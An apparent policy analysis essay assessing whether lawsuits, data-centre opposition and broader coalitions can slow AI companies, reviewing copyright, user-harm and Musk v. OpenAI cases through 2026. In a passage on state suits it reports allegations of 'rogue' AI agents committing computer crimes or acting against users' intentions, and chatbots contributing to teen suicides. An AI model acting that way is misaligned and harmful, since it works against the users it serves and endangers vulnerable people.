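Attempts to recruit artists to the campaign against extinction have had little success. A campaigner who spent about a year at PauseAI had expected people who joined over other issues to come to care about extinction risk, as people who go vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. The campaigner found a Facebook group called Artists Against Generative AI, with 80,000 members, and persuaded its organisers to share PauseAI's material, but got "literally zero uptake". Media campaigns about copyright also attracted little attention. The campaigner now thinks that everything PauseAI does should put extinction first.

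Artists do turn up when the event is also about their own concerns. In February 2026 PauseAI marched through London with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. About 300 people came, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the summer before, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. They included three authors and illustrators of picture books, one of whom had made a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". The protest was still tiny by London's standards. But Ellen's plan needs artists to sue over their own work, not to join PauseAI, so the failure on Facebook is weaker evidence against the plan than it seems.

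Warning about extinction is also a poor way to get the public to act. In a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults, the research group Social Change Lab measured how willing people were to act after reading about different harms from AI. On a scale where environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58 and extinction scored 14, the lowest of all.

Campaigners disagree about what to do with such findings. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) quotes several who want a much broader movement. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, cares most about extinction but thinks "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will pass some law on AI anyway, and that the organised groups that turn up will shape it. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a popular movement would end up dropping extinction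 risk from its demands. Leicht also thinks it could damage the safety community's best assets, its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation.

A LessWrong commenter who shared some of Leicht's doubts thought the most helpful policies were radical, such as negotiating an international pause with China. The commenter also thought that politicians would adopt such policies only if they understood the danger, and that talking about other harms would distract them from it.

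This is a serious problem for a coalition that wants legislation, because its members have to agree on what the law should say. Ellen's later plan, for a coalition to push through new laws after a market crash, has this problem. The original plan mostly avoids it, since an artist and a donor can support the same lawsuit without agreeing on anything else.

### The campaign against data centres

The best evidence that people with other motives can obstruct AI companies comes from American towns. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that voters worry about water, electricity, land and noise. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data centre projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. That roughly equals the total for all of 2025. In the second quarter, the figure was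 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports an estimate of $64 billion in halted investment for the third quarter.

On 3 November 2026, voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, as Bonatesta (2026) reports in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. They approved five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and refused to rezone four sites in Wilmington, Ohio. Nine of the 40 results were only advisory. Trapnell also cites a poll in which 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centres.

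As in the coal plant analogy, these campaigns blocked or delayed projects without their members having to believe in extinction risk. But the totals overstate how much the campaigns have slowed AI, because they include delays as well as cancellations, and a company that loses one site can look for another. The campaigns' success has also drawn in President Trump, who has come to the industry's defence, according to Levy (2026) in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*.

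The campaigns suggest that the choice of ally matters a great deal to Ellen's plan. Unlike artists, who can't vote on whether a company trains a model, residents can vote on whether a data centre is built near them. Ellen began with artists and left environmental cases until last. By 2026, opposition to data centres was obstructing tens of billions of dollars of construction every quarter, but it is less clear what safety donors could add to a movement that has grown so fast on its own.

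### How much of the hostility was about lawsuits?

Some of the hostility to Ellen's proposal was about Ellen's posts on Twitter. J C had doubts about the lawsuits, but also complained that Ellen was asking the community for money while regularly insulting it there. One of the posts J C quoted referred to "the longtermist AI con game". J C argued that such posts were relevant to an application for work that called for tact and bridge-building. Ellen stood by the views and replied with links to more specific criticisms and to posts disagreeing with two prominent critics of effective altruism, Émile Torres and Timnit Gebru.

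In a LessWrong discussion about funding AI Safety Camp, one commenter said they might have filled the camp's funding gap themselves if it weren't for Ellen. They thought wanting to stop AI was "pretty reasonable and good". When Ellen asked whether the problem was speaking out against AI models that harm communities, the commenter said no, it was Ellen's arguments that AGI is uncontrollable, which they found incomprehensible and far too confident. Ellen replied that critics were dismissing the arguments without showing what was wrong with them, and that mathematicians were working to formalise part of the case. A former participant who also rejected the arguments still thought the camp was very good. A fellow organiser said Ellen hadn't accepted any project they would have turned down.

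Votes on the EA Forum fit the same pattern. On Remmelt Ellen's page of posts, the list of lawsuits against OpenAI has a score of 55 and the September 2023 post has 28. A 2025 post criticising Anthropic's leading researchers has 79, so readers don't seem to mind attacks on AI companies. The main post on why AGI can't be controlled has only 4.

*Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* did worse, scoring −13. The most popular comment, by the user titotal, scored 121 and mainly criticized the wording of the group's press release. The release put the chance that AGI would cause extinction at over 99%, in bold and highlighted in red, and titotal thought most readers would dismiss everything after that. Ellen broadly agreed with the criticism. Another commenter thought it was too early for a blockade and expected ridicule.

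Scores like these are weak evidence. People may upvote a list of lawsuits because it is useful, without wanting to fund any of them. Forum readers are also not the company insiders whose trust is supposedly at risk. Still, nothing in the votes or comments suggests that supporting lawsuits did much damage to Ellen's standing in the safety community. Donors who like the lawsuits but dislike Ellen's other positions could also pay someone else to organise them. J C, who remained sceptical of the whole idea, said they might be persuaded to fund Katja Grace, or the organisation that planned to hire the two legal experts.

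## What have lawsuits against AI companies changed so far?

When Ellen posted the proposal in September 2023, creatives had filed six class actions against AI companies in the United States, and Ellen knew of none in the EU. By 10 March 2026 there were 90 American copyright suits, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Latest U.S. Map of Copyright Suits v. AI companies* (2026). The same site's *Latest World Map of Copyright Suits v. AI cos* (2026), published two weeks earlier, shows 27 more in other countries. Taylor Wessing lists a case by the Danish music rights organisation Koda against the song generator company Suno, and one by two Italian media companies against the AI search company Perplexity. These suits were filed even though Ellen's plan apparently never got funding.

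Decisions have come much more slowly. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and the New York Times followed in December. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that a dozen such cases went to one judge, Sidney Stein, in April 2025. The parties waited until September 2026 to ask Stein to decide, without a trial, whether OpenAI's training was fair use. In November, more than three years after the Authors Guild sued, Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders.

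The eight cases below cover copyright, harm to users and OpenAI's founding mission.

| Case | Claim | Time from filing to outcome | Remedy | Did a court halt training or deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic (US) | Anthropic used pirated books to train Claude | 23 months to final approval of a settlement | $1.5 billion and destruction of the pirated files | No |
| Kadrey v. Meta (US) | Meta trained its models on authors' books | 2 years to a fair use ruling for Meta | None for the training | No |
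| Doe v. GitHub (US) | Microsoft and OpenAI took programmers' code | Nearly 4 years to defeat on appeal | None | No |
| Andersen v. Stability AI (US) | Stability trained an image generator on artists' work | 19 months until a judge let part of the case proceed | None at that stage | No |
| Getty Images v. Stability AI (UK) | Stability used Getty's photographs | 34 months to judgment | A finding of limited trademark infringement | No |
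| GEMA v. OpenAI (Germany) | ChatGPT stored and reproduced song lyrics | 12 months to a first judgment | An injunction and liability for damages, open to appeal | Only for those lyrics |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies (US) | A chatbot contributed to a boy's suicide | About 15 months to a settlement | Undisclosed | No |
| Musk v. OpenAI (US) | OpenAI betrayed its non-profit mission | 21 months from the federal filing to a verdict | None | No |

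A German case came closest to the injunctions Ellen wanted. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics, that this counted as copying, and that the EU's text and data mining exceptions did not permit it. The court ordered OpenAI to stop. One of Ellen's critics had offered money for any case likely to finish within 6 to 12 months, and this was the only one to get even a first judgment that fast. If other courts adopt this reasoning for every memorised work, companies may have to retrain their models or find ways to prevent memorisation, but they could still build larger models.

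A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Stability's image generator, ruling that the model did not store copies of Getty's photographs. According to the *AI copyright et al litigation scoreboard*, Getty had already dropped its main copyright claims because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. A company can apparently avoid that part of British copyright law by training its models elsewhere.

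### American rulings on fair use

Judges in the United States have mostly let developers train on copyrighted work. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarises three rulings. In Bartz, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use, but that building a general library from pirated books was not. In Kadrey, Judge Vince Chhabria thought training a language model on books would usually not be fair use, but he ruled for Meta because the authors' lawyers had argued the case poorly. Ross Intelligence, a legal search company, was the only one of the three defendants to lose on the training itself, and it appealed.

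The prediction market that Ellen cited put the chance of a ban at 24%. That looks too high after these rulings, although Stein's decision could change the odds.

The Kadrey ruling is much like the bad precedent that Ellen warned a badly prepared case could set. The programmers who sued over code shared on GitHub also lost partly through poor preparation. In September 2026 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case because they had not said clearly enough that they wanted to argue about the material that went into the AI, as Law360 reports in *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*. The artists suing Stability AI made mistakes in their first complaint, and a judge threw out parts of it in October 2023. They had to amend it and wait until August 2024 for permission to proceed with some of the new version.

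Those setbacks support Ellen's wish to spend money on legal preparation before filing lawsuits. But money doesn't guarantee good preparation. The plaintiffs in Kadrey were represented by the firm of David Boies, one of the best-known litigators in the United States.

Ross Intelligence is the clearest example of a lawsuit stopping an AI company. Thomson Reuters sued it in May 2020 for using material from Westlaw, a legal database, to train its search tool. Ross closed in January 2021, saying that the lawsuit had made it impossible to raise money. The court's ruling on fair use came four years later. So a lawsuit can scare off investors long before a verdict, as Ellen later hoped would happen to OpenAI. But Ross was a small start-up, and Thomson Reuters was a large corporation that could pay for years of litigation. When OpenAI or Google is the defendant, it usually has more money for litigation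 than the plaintiff.

### What did the Anthropic settlement cost the company?

The largest payout so far was for piracy, since Alsup had already ruled that the training was legal. Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate websites and faced a trial over those copies. American copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringes. For the roughly 482,000 books in the settlement, the maximum would have been over $72 billion, far more than Anthropic could have paid.

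Instead, the company agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The settlement is the largest known in a US copyright case, and the judge rejected objections that it was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026).

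Anthropic said its revenue was running at over $5 billion a year in August 2025. At $5 billion, the $1.5 billion settlement equalled about 110 days of revenue. According to the writer Benjamin Todd, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was running at $100 billion a year by July 2026. If Anthropic earned half of that, the settlement equalled about 11 days of its revenue, and if it earned a quarter, about 22 days.

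Anthropic grew while the number of pirated books stayed fixed, so the same payment became easier to afford every month. This is a serious weakness of using damages to slow a fast-growing industry when courts are slow. Investors seemed untroubled even at the start, since Anthropic announced a $13 billion funding round in the same week as the settlement. A verdict near the maximum might have stopped the company, but the authors had little reason to hold out for one, because a bankrupt company could not have paid them.

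Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files. Ellen had wanted courts to restrict the data companies use, and the lawsuit did remove an illegal dataset. But the settlement didn't affect Anthropic's existing models, and Alsup had also ruled that the company could buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans. Buying a second-hand paperback for this costs much less than the roughly $3,000 per book that Anthropic agreed to pay in the settlement.

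### From lawsuits to licences

Other copyright owners have accepted payment, as the commenter who wrote about royalties predicted. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) tracks which news publishers are suing AI companies and which are signing deals with them. The New York Times has done both, licensing its articles to Amazon in 2025 while suing OpenAI.

Warner Music and other record companies sued the AI music company Suno in 2024, and Warner settled in November 2025. The settlement led Suno to promise that in 2026 it would retire its existing song generators and replace them with more advanced ones trained on licensed music. That could be a good result for musicians who want to be paid, but it would do little to slow AI down.

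The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposes expanding copyright, even where this would restrain AI companies. It argues that requiring permission would also burden scientists who use machine learning to study published text. It doubts that artists would gain much, because publishers and studios can make them sign over the new rights as a condition of work. The foundation prefers to address AI's harms through privacy, labour and competition law. Ellen's template also includes privacy and labour claims, so Ellen could accept much of this argument and start with those claims.

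The AI companies also have political support on copyright. In July 2025 President Trump said that an AI programme could not succeed if its developers had to pay for every article and book it learned from. If courts required them to pay, the companies would have a sympathetic president when they asked Congress to remove the requirement.

### Harm to users

Lawsuits about harm to users have changed products faster than the copyright suits have. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI, which introduced parental controls about five weeks later. In the Garcia case, a mother sued Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. A year later, in November 2025, the company stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its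 chatbots.

No court ordered either change, and politicians and journalists were also pressing the companies, so the lawsuits were only part of the cause. Character.AI did limit its deployment by giving up a whole group of customers. But neither change restricted how capable a model either company could build.

By autumn 2026 state governments were bringing such cases too. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 complaints filed against the company on 13 and 14 October, eight of them by state attorneys general. Florida had already sued in June. The litigation group Tech Justice Law and its partners, who had already filed a dozen other complaints, filed four of the private ones. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026).

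The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. Some of their allegations could also have come from AI safety researchers. The states allege that OpenAI rushed out models without enough testing and broke a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. They also warn of "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes or act against their users' intentions, and cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

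The Iowa claim is much more relevant to extinction risk than a dispute over song lyrics, because a company that lost would have to be more careful with systems that act on their own. These complaints are only allegations, so liability may still be as hard to establish as Ellen expected. OpenAI could also answer part of the main charge by making fewer promises about safety, which would not make its models safer. The states can pay for their own lawyers, so safety donors could add little to these suits besides expertise.

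### Pollution

Ellen expected environmental cases to come last. An early one was over gas turbines that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was running without permits at its data centre in Memphis. In June 2025 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave notice that it would sue. The next month the county health department granted xAI a permit for 15 turbines. Residents have good reasons to want permit rules enforced, but a company that lacks a permit can apply for one, and its computers may keep running while it waits.

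### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk helped found OpenAI as a non-profit that would develop AI for the good of humanity, and accused its leaders of abandoning that mission for money. He sued in a state court in February 2024 and in a federal court that August, then asked for an injunction to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company.

In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she found it a "toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, so he had not shown that he would probably win. But she brought the trial forward because of the public interest in the question, as TheWrap reported in *Elon Musk's Request to Stop OpenAI From Going For-Profit Blocked by Judge*. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, six months before the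 trial began.

On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors deliberated for two hours and never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Musk had wanted up to $134 billion and the removal of two executives, and said he would appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). Musk is one of the world's richest people and could not get an injunction in time, so donors with a few hundred thousand dollars should not count on getting one.

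People worried about AI safety tried to file outside briefs in the case. *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*, a post on the EA Forum, recounts that the judge accepted one from Encode, an advocacy group, but refused one from twelve former OpenAI employees because it made factual claims and did not help with the legal issues before her. A commenter on the LessWrong copy pointed out that Musk could have had the employees give evidence directly. Encode had argued that the conversion would be bad for the public, a point neither side was making. At trial, the judge ruled that existential risk was outside the scope of the case.

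Taking part also burdened Encode, a small organisation, because OpenAI subpoenaed it for documents in 2025.

The lawsuit did reveal useful information. Ilya Sutskever, another of OpenAI's founders, testified about a 52-page memo in which he had accused the chief executive, Sam Altman, of a pattern of lying. He wrote it for board members before they dismissed Altman in 2023. Regulators, journalists and employees can use such evidence even though Musk lost, and they might never have seen it without the lawsuit.

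### How much time would a court-ordered delay gain?

A voluntary delay at Anthropic gives a rough idea of how much time slowing one company might gain. In November 2026 the company said it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. At the same ratio, delaying Anthropic's pretraining by a year would postpone them by 17 to 26 days.

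But the estimate applies only loosely to courts. Anthropic chose the timing itself and carried on with smaller-scale research. A judge might stop a company from selling a model, which would deprive it of the money to build the next one. A precedent about training data could affect all its American competitors. Rulings like these might delay AI by more than the ratio suggests, though an order to pay for some books might not delay it at all.

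### Lawsuits against slowing down

Opponents of a slowdown can also sue. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development. Even if the subscribers lose, the case gives company lawyers a reason to advise against any joint restraint.

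OpenAI used a related argument against Musk in April 2025, when it countersued and accused him of trying to slow it down for his own benefit. Donors who follow Ellen's example and say openly that they fund lawsuits to slow AI companies can expect the companies to quote them in court.
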